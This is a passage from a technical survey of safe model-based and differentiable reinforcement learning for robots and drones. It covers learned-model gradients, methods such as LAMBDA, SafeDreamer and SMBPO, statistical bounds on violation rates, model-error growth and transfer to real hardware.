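The prediction is never off by more than 1 cm, but its derivative with respect to speed is $0.5 + \cos(100u)$. The true derivative is 0.5 everywhere, while this one ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and has the wrong sign at a third of all speeds. Conversely, a network that always places the cart 1 m too far to the right makes useless predictions but has exact derivatives.

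The training data may also lack the information needed to learn accurate derivatives. *Learning Implicit Solves for Dynamic Simulations* (2026) presents a learned simulator with differentiable rollouts, but its experiments don't measure gradient accuracy. It warns that training at a single stiffness value does not establish accurate derivatives with respect to stiffness. The same applies to actions. If a car always braked at the same rate in the recordings, they contain no evidence of what braking harder would do.

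### Does the policy gradient pass through the learned model?

Many safe methods learn a model, but not all of them differentiate it. In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) differentiate the learned model to obtain gradients of both the reward and the probability of staying safe.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which backpropagates reward and safety cost through a learned world model. LAMBDA treats the state as fixed when the policy takes it as input, so its gradient omits how earlier actions change later ones by changing the state. In the two-step cart example, this would ignore that the cart drives more slowly once it has moved closer to its target, and the derivative of the final position would come out as 1.75 instead of 1.5.

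*Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a planner that searches for a good action sequence at every step. The gradient passes through this search and the learned dynamics to train a network that expands a short code into a full action sequence.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents three versions of its method. Two choose actions by sampling plans, which requires no derivatives. The third trains a policy inside the world model, and the paper describes this as stochastic backpropagation, meaning that gradients pass through the randomly sampled rollouts. However, the printed loss function blocks the gradients of both reward and cost. A policy trained with the loss as printed would learn nothing about either, so the description in words is presumably correct.

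*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents safe model-based policy optimisation (SMBPO), which uses the model to generate extra experience and trains a network on it to estimate the value of each action. SMBPO differentiates that network instead of the dynamics, so errors in the model's predictions still do harm but errors in its derivatives do not.

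| Method | Gradient through the learned dynamics? | Treatment of model uncertainty | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process policy search | Yes | Spread of the predicted states | Minimum probability that a whole run is safe |
| LAMBDA | Yes, except through the policy's input | Highest cost among five sampled models | Limit on average total cost |
| SafeDreamer, planning versions | No | No explicit estimate | Limit on each plan's cost, scaled up to a whole run |
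| SafeDreamer, policy version | Yes, according to the text | No explicit estimate | Limit on total cost |
| Constrained differentiable cross-entropy method | Yes, to train the action decoder | Several networks | No violation within the plan |
| SMBPO | No | Several networks, averaged | Penalty for reaching an unsafe state |

### How optimisation exploits model errors

An optimiser searches for policies that score well in the model, and some policies score well only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose training considers 100 policies that all have a true average cost of 30, against a limit of 25. If the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3, each policy has a 5% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one does is 99%. Gradients probably make the problem worse, because they direct the search towards favourable errors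 rather than finding them by chance.

Pessimism reduces this risk. The program can fit several models and require the policy to meet the limit in all of them. With five models whose errors are independent, the chance that any of the 100 unsafe policies passes all five falls to about 1 in 40,000. Real models share many errors because they learn from the same data, so the protection is weaker.

Pessimism also rejects good policies. A policy with a true cost of 22 is within the limit. It would pass a check against a single model 84% of the time, but would pass against all five models only 42% of the time. More data shrinks the models' errors and reduces these rejections, but collecting it means running a policy on the real system.

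*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) notes that checking whether a policy stays within a safety limit requires accurate cost estimates, but model errors accumulate over a rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Its method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than model-free methods and stayed within the limits about as well.

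### A safety check before every real trial

A Gaussian process predicts a value together with its uncertainty. Polymenakos and colleagues use one to predict how much each state variable will change in the next step. The prediction depends mainly on recorded situations similar to the current one. In the simplest case, the similarity of two inputs at a distance $d$ is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$. After one noise-free observation of a change $y$, the predicted change and its variance at distance $d$ are

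$$k\,y \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-k^2.$$

The variance is zero at the observed point, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3, so the model's uncertainty is high where it has no data. The model's slope at the observed point is zero whatever the true slope is, so this is another case where the prediction is exact but its derivative is uninformative. More observations nearby correct the slope.

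To predict several steps ahead, the program passes the mean and variance from one step to the next. The true distribution soon becomes complicated, so the program replaces it at each step with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. The chain rule then gives the derivatives of every mean and variance with respect to the policy parameters, in a forward recursion like the one for a known model.

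If $q_t$ is the predicted probability that the system is safe at step $t$, the method estimates the probability of a safe run as

$$Q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t.$$

This product can underestimate the probability of a safe run. Suppose there is a 5% chance of strong wind, which would make all 20 steps of a run unsafe. The true probability of a safe run is 95%, but the product is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

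Training maximises $R + \xi Q$, where $R$ is the expected reward and ξ a weight. Before the policy runs on the real system, the program checks whether $Q$ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. If it doesn't, the program raises ξ and optimises again without a real trial. If the policy passes comfortably, the program lowers ξ, runs the policy and adds the new data to the model. ξ resembles a Lagrange multiplier, except that the program can correct it before an accident happens.

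The main test was a simulated junction where one car had to cross without hitting another. The table compares the method against fixed penalties over 48 training runs of up to 15 trials each.

| Method | Trials | Collisions | Share of trials | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adjusted weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85.3% | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
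| Fixed weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11.3% | 9.96 |

The method kept the risk below the permitted 10% per trial. The best fixed weight had a slightly lower collision rate, but somebody would have to find that weight first, and doubling it caused more collisions. In one of the 48 runs, no policy passed the safety check, so no trial took place.

In a simulated building, the policy had to heat one room from 15 to 20 °C while a second room on the same air supply stayed below 20.5 °C. Policies optimised with the new method or a fixed penalty never broke the limit, while those optimised without the limit broke it in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average. The temperature error was 0.95 °C with the new method, 0.94 °C without the limit and 1.24 °C with the fixed penalty.

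In the third task, a swimming robot had to keep its joint angles within limits. The new method broke the limits in one episode out of ten on average, exactly the permitted rate. With a fixed weight of 10, only 0.3 episodes out of ten broke the limits, but the best return fell from 7.63 to 4.80. These counts exclude the ten episodes of random actions that supplied the first data, which would matter on a real robot.

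The swimmer has eight state variables. Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and don't suit camera images, so later work mostly uses neural networks.

### LAMBDA and the worst of five models

Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. The robots see only camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. LAMBDA therefore learns a compact internal state from the images, and it learns to predict the reward and the safety cost.

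To estimate the uncertainty in its learned model, LAMBDA records how the network's weights vary during training and samples five versions of the model from that variation. It simulates 15 steps in each version and uses learned critics to estimate the costs and rewards after that. It takes the highest of the five cost estimates and, separately, the highest of the five reward estimates. If the cost estimates are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 30, their average of 22.8 is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses 30, which is over the limit, and makes the policy more cautious.

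For normally distributed estimates, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the safety margin shrinks as the models' estimates converge. Optimism about reward instead encourages the robot to try promising behaviour where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the new data then correct the model.

LAMBDA enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual multiplier. After one or two million steps, its average cost per 1,000-step episode ranged from 9.1 to 23.1 across the six tasks, below the limit of 25. None of the three model-free methods used for comparison met the limit on every task.

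However, LAMBDA was much less safe during training. Its average training cost works out at 17 to 46 per 1,000 steps across the six tasks and is above 25 on five of them. Yarden As and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the limits throughout training remains an open problem.

The reward comparison also depends heavily on one task. Relative to an unconstrained PPO policy, LAMBDA averaged 1.53 across all six tasks and CPO averaged 0.70. Without the task that uses a four-legged robot, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and CPO 0.98, although CPO broke the limit on all five remaining tasks.

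A version of LAMBDA that averaged the five models earned less reward and was less safe. This comparison removed both pessimism and optimism, so it doesn't show how much pessimism alone reduces reward. LAMBDA failed to push a box to a goal, apparently because the box hid the goal from the camera. It solved the task safely when the box was partly transparent.

### Planning by sampling

The cross-entropy method plans without derivatives. It draws random action sequences, predicts the result of each with the learned model, and keeps the best few. It then fits a normal distribution to those and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. The constrained version picks the best few only from sequences whose predicted cost is within the limit. If too few qualify, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.

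*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combined this with an ensemble of networks to estimate the model's uncertainty. Its planner caused far fewer violations in Safety Gym than earlier methods. But the planner has no critic, so it ignores everything after the end of the plan. When As and colleagues put such a planner into LAMBDA's world model, it did considerably worse than LAMBDA's policy. The planner apparently failed to find goals outside the camera's view, whereas LAMBDA typically turned the robot until the goal was visible.

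The planning versions of SafeDreamer draw 500 random sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds and scale each plan's predicted cost up to a whole episode. For a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 2, a 15-step plan may have a predicted cost of at most 0.03, so even one expected collision rules it out. Huang and colleagues avoided a limit of zero because small model errors give even a perfectly safe plan a slightly positive cost, and the planner would reject every plan.

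On five camera-based tasks, the version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues also lowered LAMBDA's cost limit to 2, so different limits don't explain the result. The planning version earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the trained policy was better at pushing a box, which required an unusual manoeuvre that the planner rarely found.

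In one racing task, the cost fell from 580 with the unconstrained method to 0.04, while the reward fell by less than 2%. In another, the cost fell from 56 to 0.43, but the reward fell by 21%.

One of the comparison methods planned 15 steps ahead in the true simulator, and it too struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. Even with a perfect model, a planner can evidently be unsafe if accidents happen beyond its horizon.

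### Differentiating the planner

Ordinary cross-entropy planning has no useful derivative, because a small change in a plan's score usually leaves the list of best plans unchanged and occasionally swaps one plan for another. The constrained differentiable version instead gives each plan a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the number of plans the ordinary version would keep. If three plans score 2, 1 and 0 and the ordinary version would keep one, the weights are about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Raising the second plan's score slightly now raises its weight slightly. The method calculates one set of weights for reward and another for safety, then averages them.

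This helps with objective mismatch, which arises because the model with the smallest prediction error is not necessarily the best one for control. A model may predict a robot's position well in open space but badly near walls, where errors matter most. Gradients from the task can in principle improve the model in such regions, but in the printed algorithm they train only the action decoder, and the dynamics model still learns from prediction error.

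In a Safety Gym task, the method caused 29.75 violations in the first 5,000 iterations, compared with 56.21 for ordinary cross-entropy planning and 812.4 for CPO. But the ordinary planner didn't account for the safety limit, so this comparison doesn't show whether differentiability helped. A constrained planner without derivatives would have been the right comparison.

In a second experiment, the method controlled the cooling of a simulated office building. On the test day, it never broke the comfort limit, while ordinary planning broke it three times and CPO four times. It used about 1% more energy than either. The limit on how often the chillers switch on and off was harder to meet. The method broke it four times, ordinary planning eight times and CPO seven times.

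### Foreseeing accidents that are already unavoidable

SMBPO uses its model mainly to check for states like that of the car 8 m from a wall, which hasn't crashed but can no longer stop in time. Thomas and colleagues call such states irrecoverable and assume that an accident follows within $H^*$ steps of entering one. Using the model to predict at least $H^*$ steps ahead can therefore reveal the danger.

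In their theory, an unsafe state ends the task and gives a reward of $-C$ at every later step. Every safe action is then worth more than every unsafe one if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and accidents within 10 steps, $C$ only has to exceed 0.11. Such a small penalty is enough because it never stops. With accidents up to 100 steps away, $C$ has to exceed 1.73, since the robot can collect more reward before the penalty begins.

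For a learned model, the guarantee requires a set of predictions that always contains the true next state, and a policy that assumes the worst member of that set. It covers only states where some action still has a high enough value under this assumption. The guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published and tested, which trains on ten-step rollouts from an ensemble and averages the resulting values. They found that assuming the worst case was too conservative and "harmed exploration".

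The tests used four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than safe methods without a model, with far fewer violations. The paper plots the violations but gives no totals. A larger $C$ reduced violations further but slowed the growth of the reward.

### True rollouts with learned derivatives

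Often an accurate simulator exists but provides no derivatives. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, then use the simulator $F$ for the rollout and a learned model $\hat F$ only for the gradient:

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t), \qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial \hat F}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

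The program evaluates the derivatives of $\hat F$ at the states that the simulator produced, so prediction errors don't accumulate.

Suppose a learned model of the cart adds 10 cm to every step but is otherwise exact. With θ = 0.5, the cart settles 40 cm beyond its target in the learned model, and a policy trained there would learn to compensate for an overshoot that the real cart doesn't have. In the decoupled method, the cart approaches the target, and the gradient is exact because the constant error has zero derivative. Decoupling doesn't help with the rippled network described earlier, because its derivatives are wrong even though its predictions are good.

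Amigo and colleagues' method, decoupled forward-backward model-based policy optimisation (DMO), works with several first-order algorithms, including SHAC. When they used the learned model to produce the rollouts as well as the gradients, final performance fell to about half on average. The decoupled gradient was also closer in direction to the exact gradient of a differentiable simulator than the gradient computed from the learned model's own rollouts.

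DMO needed fewer than 4 million simulated steps, less than a tenth of what PPO needed, and still performed better than PPO did after 160 million. It reduced training time by much less, up to 20%, because it also has to train the model. A real Unitree Go2 walked on four legs and balanced on its front legs using policies that DMO trained in a simulator that doesn't provide derivatives.

Amigo and colleagues tested no safety limits, but their method is well suited to them. The program could measure the safety cost in the simulator, so a Lagrange multiplier would respond to actual violations there even when predictions were too favourable. The safety cost would need a usable gradient, as the reward already does. The method also needs a simulator that takes little compute to run. If the real machine replaced the simulator, every rollout would be a real trial.

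Other methods use a simpler model for the gradient than for the rollout. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) corrects a simple drone model with a learned network during the rollout, but backpropagates only through the simple model's equations. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) simulates a drone in detail, without learned dynamics, and takes gradients from a model that ignores the delay before the motors respond. This made training faster without worsening the policy. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls the best way to combine differentiable simulation with learned dynamics an open question.

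### Deciding when to trust the model

Recent safe methods also try to limit the model's influence when it is unreliable. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) train a cautious policy alongside a planner. The robot carries out the planner's action only if the estimated reward is at least as high as for the policy's action and the estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy.

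The planner predicts the results of several action sequences from the policy and uses their average reward and cost as thresholds, instead of a fixed cost limit. If the averages are 8 and 0.3, it looks for plans with a reward of at least 8 and a cost of at most 0.3. The cost threshold falls as the policy becomes safer.

The policy's gradient doesn't pass through the dynamics, because the policy learns through value networks and trains on simulated states that follow recorded actions. The method takes the highest prediction in an ensemble as the cost of each planned step, but it averages the estimates of what follows the plan. Latyshev and colleagues report nearly zero violations across a range of tasks in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. However, the switch relies on learned value estimates, so an error that makes a dangerous plan look safe can also make the robot choose that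 plan.

Sampling-based planning continues as well, and *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) extends it to constraints that differ in priority.

Zhou and colleagues' control-affine method uses a different form of pessimism, which allows for past prediction errors. Comparing predictions with new measurements can reveal an error that disagreement between models misses because all the models share it. The method also has a probabilistic guarantee, whereas LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and the method of Latyshev and colleagues are supported only by good test results.

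## Testing the trained policy and moving it to the real system

Ten test flights without a crash are weak evidence that a policy is safe. A drone that crashed on a quarter of its flights would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. A simulator can run thousands more flights, but they are useful only if the real drone behaves much like the simulated one.

### What a clean record proves

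If a policy breaks its limit in a share $p$ of independent trials, the chance of $n$ trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended 3/n as an approximate upper bound on the risk of a complication that a surgeon has not yet seen in n patients, provided n is more than 30. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, applies the same bound to robots and gives a failure rate of at most 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

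Tan and colleagues repeated ten simulated flights with a real drone and saw no intrusions. With only ten flights, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 flights without an intrusion, or about seven and a half hours in the air at nine seconds per flight.

If some trials fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper bound, which is the violation rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would have a probability of only 5%. One crash in ten flights gives an upper bound of 39%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this method to certify policies and resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every run, because the method requires independent trials.

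When violations are rare, the exact bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, which Drgoňa and colleagues used for differentiable predictive control. If 7,000 rollouts contain no violations, the upper bound on the unsafe share at 99% confidence is 0.07% with the exact method, compared with 1.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

### When the bound is too optimistic

Tan and colleagues' fixed-penalty policy, trained with first-order gradients, hit nothing in 10,240 simulated flights. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the crash rate, but the flights weren't independent. They used only 64 pillar layouts, with 160 flights in each, and one awkward gap in a layout could cause many crashes. If all the flights in a layout succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 64 trials and the bound would be 4.6%. The appropriate bound is between the two. *Physical AI*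 warns of the same problem in real tests, where trials may share a setup or an operator.

The bound also applies only to the tested conditions. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of pillars and narrowed the gaps, the same policy entered a pillar in at least one flight in twenty.

Choosing a policy by its test record also makes it look safer than it is. Suppose an engineer has 20 policies that each crash on 10% of flights, and tests each one on ten flights. About seven will have a clean record by luck. The chosen policy needs new test flights, and so does any policy the engineer changes after a crash.

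### Recording more than crashes

Measuring even an ordinary success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands. Small samples also make it hard to compare two policies. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% probability that the second was better.

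A graded score uses each trial more efficiently than a record of success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where it took 80 trials to establish a difference between policies from success or failure alone, but only 18 with a continuous score. For a drone, the natural score is the smallest clearance on each flight. Ten flights that pass 2 cm from a pillar are more worrying than ten that pass 70 cm away, even though a crash count would rate them the same.

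### How a small model error grows

Let $f(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the policy controls the real machine, and let $\hat f(s)$ be the model's prediction of that state. Suppose the one-step prediction is never off by more than ε, and one step of the model multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. The closed-loop sensitivity $L$ depends on the policy as well as the machine, because a policy that steers the machine back towards its path shrinks deviations.

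Start the model and the machine in the same state, and let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the real state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. Then

$$e_{k+1} \le \lVert \hat f(\hat s_k)-\hat f(s_k)\rVert + \lVert \hat f(s_k)-f(s_k)\rVert \le L\,e_k+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the old error, carried forward by the model, and the second is the new error. Since $e_0 = 0$, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing the series gives

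$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}.$$

If $L = 1$, the bound is $k\varepsilon$. If $L$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. The table shows the bound for a one-step error of 1 cm.

| Closed-loop sensitivity | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 3 m |
| 1.05 | 0.13 m | 2.1 m | 450 km |

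For the cart whose learned model added 10 cm to every step, $L = 0.75$, so the formula gives a limit of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 m. In the learned model, the cart settled exactly that far beyond its target.

The one-step error has to include every state variable, not only position. *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that air resistance slows the drone by more than 5 m/s² at speeds above 9 m/s. After one 1/15-second step, a model without air resistance would get the drone's position wrong by only about 1 cm, but its speed wrong by 0.33 m/s. If the policy didn't correct for this, the position would be 2.5 m off after a second.

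They avoided this error by calibrating the simulator, which took very little data. They replayed six seconds of recorded flight to measure the delay between a command and the drone's response, and one minute to measure air resistance. They also varied the air resistance around the measured value during training, so that the policy wouldn't depend on its exact value.

### Setting a safety margin

A planner can allow for model error as it does for wind, by widening every pillar, here by $e_k$ plus the drone's radius on each side. In Tan and colleagues' room, where the narrowest gaps are 1.4 m, a margin of 13 cm for a ten-step plan leaves plenty of room. But with $L = 1.05$ and an error of 1 cm per step, the margin exceeds 0.7 m after 31 steps, or less than a second, and closes these gaps. Halving the one-step error only delays this to 43 steps. With $L = 0.9$, a 10 cm margin is enough for a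 flight of any length, so a policy that corrects its own deviations can help more than a better model.

These margins are often much larger than necessary. The bound assumes that every step has the largest possible error and that all the errors add up in the worst direction. If $L = 1$ and errors of 1 cm point randomly forwards or backwards, the typical deviation after 100 steps is 10 cm, whereas the bound is 1 m. The bound also uses the highest sensitivity anywhere, so one delicate manoeuvre can determine the margin for the whole flight.

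The choice of distance between states can make the bound even worse. Suppose each step multiplies the velocity error by 0.9, and the new position error is 0.9 times the old one plus half the velocity error. Both errors eventually decay to zero, but a single step can increase their combined size by 18%. With $L = 1.18$, the bound grows without limit even though the real deviation doesn't. Giving velocity errors more weight in the distance brings $L$ below 1.

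A safety filter avoids most of this growth because it starts from the measured state at every step. If it checks one step ahead, its margin only has to cover the sensor error and one step of model error, provided its safe set already allows for both.

The engineer can also measure the margin. In Tan and colleagues' 100 flights in the more detailed Gazebo simulator, the deepest intrusion into a pillar was 97 mm. If those flights were independent, the formula for clean records gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of similar flights would go deeper. A margin of 10 cm is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it isn't a guarantee. Retraining with wider pillars changes the policy, so the engineer has to repeat the test.

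### Camera-based flight

Zhang and colleagues tested their drone in forests, in parks and indoors, where it also avoided moving obstacles despite training only with stationary ones. The most informative safety test was a controlled course with boxes and trees, which the drone flew ten times at each target speed of 4, 7 and 10 m/s.

The policy that used only a depth camera and the drone's orientation completed all 30 flights without a crash. So did a version that received its velocity from a motion-capture system. A third version estimated its velocity from camera images and motion sensors. These estimates drifted, so it sometimes crashed, especially at higher speeds. A test with perfect state information would not have revealed this problem.

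Thirty flights without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate for that mix of speeds, but the bound is 26% for the ten flights at the highest speed. The results from this course are also weak evidence about the forest flights, where the drone reaches 20 m/s and travels 1.3 m between camera images at that speed. Zhang and colleagues counted successes and crashes but didn't report how close the drone came to the obstacles.

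### Walking robots

Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, trained a policy for Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. They took the robot's state at each step from a detailed, non-differentiable simulator and the gradient from a simplified model of the robot's body. When they ran the simplified model without correcting its state from the simulator, small errors accumulated and the robot did not learn to walk usefully.

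The finished policy worked on the real robot without further training. It walked forwards and backwards with several gaits, crossed soft ground and recovered from unexpected pushes. Song and colleagues didn't count falls, so these demonstrations don't show how often the policy fails.

Their first-order training method also had trouble learning from falls. A fixed 200-point penalty for falling made PPO's policies more robust but had no effect on first-order training, because the derivative of a constant is zero. A critic that predicts the penalty could supply a gradient, but their method had no critic.

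In *DiffSim2Real*, Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues (2024) trained a larger robot, ANYmal D, entirely in a differentiable simulator. They followed *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion via Differentiable Simulation* (Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues, 2024) in their choice of contact model. With soft contact, the simulated robot learned to hop, and with hard contact it placed its feet badly and sometimes fell. A smooth approximation to hard contact, similar to the one Aditya and colleagues used for their humanoid, produced a stable gait that also worked on the real robot.

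Before using first-order gradients, Bagajo and colleagues trained a policy with PPO in their simulator and checked that it also worked in a second simulator with hard contact. This check helps locate faults, because if the PPO policy transfers and the first-order policy doesn't, the problem is probably in the gradients or the training setup rather than the physics.

SHAC needed less than a tenth of PPO's samples, but it learned to walk only after the robot's inertia was simplified and the reward was changed. It was trained on flat ground, and its gait was no better than those from the best existing methods. No fall rate was reported.

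### Adapting during flight

A policy can also correct for model errors after deployment. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues keep training a drone's policy while it flies. Every three seconds, the program fits three small neural networks to the last few seconds of flight to predict the acceleration missing from the simple drone model. Every five seconds, it updates the policy in the corrected simulator, which takes about a second and a half.

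The table gives the average distance from the target while hovering in a detailed simulator. The strong disturbance was a constant push of 2 m/s² along each axis. DATT is a policy trained with PPO under random pushes of up to 1 m/s² per axis, and it also estimates the disturbance in flight.

| Method | No disturbance | Strong disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no adaptation | 0.128 m | 1.228 m |
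| Adaptive predictive control | 0.091 m | 0.552 m |
| DATT | 0.013 m | 0.231 m |
| Adaptation with first-order gradients | 0.015 m | 0.105 m |

Under the strong disturbance, DATT crashed the drone on both the circle and the figure of eight, while the adapting policy stayed within 0.35 m of the path on average. Training under varied conditions evidently offers limited protection against conditions outside the training range.

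Pan and colleagues increased a real drone's weight by 37% and added wind from a fan. The policy compensated after two or three updates, which took 10 to 15 seconds. The researchers measured distance from the target and included no obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show whether adaptation keeps a drone within safety limits. A drone that is 1.2 m off course for several seconds could easily hit a pillar, so a separate safety filter or a wide margin would have to protect it until the policy adapts.

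Adaptation can also reinforce its own errors. Pan and colleagues note that errors in the learned correction affect the policy, which determines what data the program collects next.

Starting cautiously reduces the danger of running a policy on the real system. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a drone started with a peak speed of 2.0 m/s and reached 7.3 m/s after about 100 seconds of real flight. The method uses the closed-loop sensitivity to decide how much faster the drone can follow its path, and a barrier function to enforce safety.

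### Training for robustness

Bochem and colleagues, who had found that SHAC's policies lose performance faster than PPO's when contact properties change, tried to fix this with sharpness-aware training. The idea is to find policy weights that still work well after small changes. Each update takes two steps:

1. The program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the training loss.
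2. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

The first step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \rho\,\frac{D^2 g}{\lVert D g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, and ρ sets the size of the change. Large weights therefore move further. With weights of 2 and 0.1, a gradient of (1, 1) and ρ = 0.1, the changes are about 0.2 and 0.0005.

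In simulation, Bochem and colleagues replaced part of each action with random noise. Ordinary SHAC's reward on a four-legged robot dropped steeply when the noise made up about 5% of the action. The sharpness-aware version had no such drop, and its reward was higher than PPO's up to a noise level of 15%. It was also more robust to changes in friction. Its training took 71% longer for the four-legged robot and 90% longer for a humanoid. With larger values of ρ, the policies also needed more samples to reach their best performance.

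These tests measured only reward. A policy that keeps its reward under noise probably falls less often, but it could also keep moving fast while passing closer to obstacles. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real robot or with a safety limit.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| The Lagrange multiplier keeps growing | The safety cost has no ceiling, or no policy can meet the limit | Whether the cost levels off in deep violations |
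| A few gradients are enormous | Stiff contact, or a window that is too long | Gradient size at each step of the rollout |
| Crashes occur but the safety gradient is zero | A fixed crash penalty, or a jump in the cost | Whether the cost changes with distance from the hazard |
| The safety filter corrects the same actions throughout training | The filter removes the gradient | Whether the training loss penalises corrections |
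| Predicted safety cost is low but measured cost is high | The policy exploits errors in a learned model | Predicted and measured cost on the same runs |
| A robot walks in one simulator and falls in another | Contact is too soft in training | How far the feet sink into the floor |
| The real machine responds late or reaches the wrong speed | The model omits a delay or air resistance | A replay of recorded commands in the simulator |
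| Slight noise causes a large loss of performance | The policy depends on exact training conditions | Performance with 5% noise in the actions |
| Performance worsens after an update in flight | The learned correction is wrong | Its predictions on the newest flight data |
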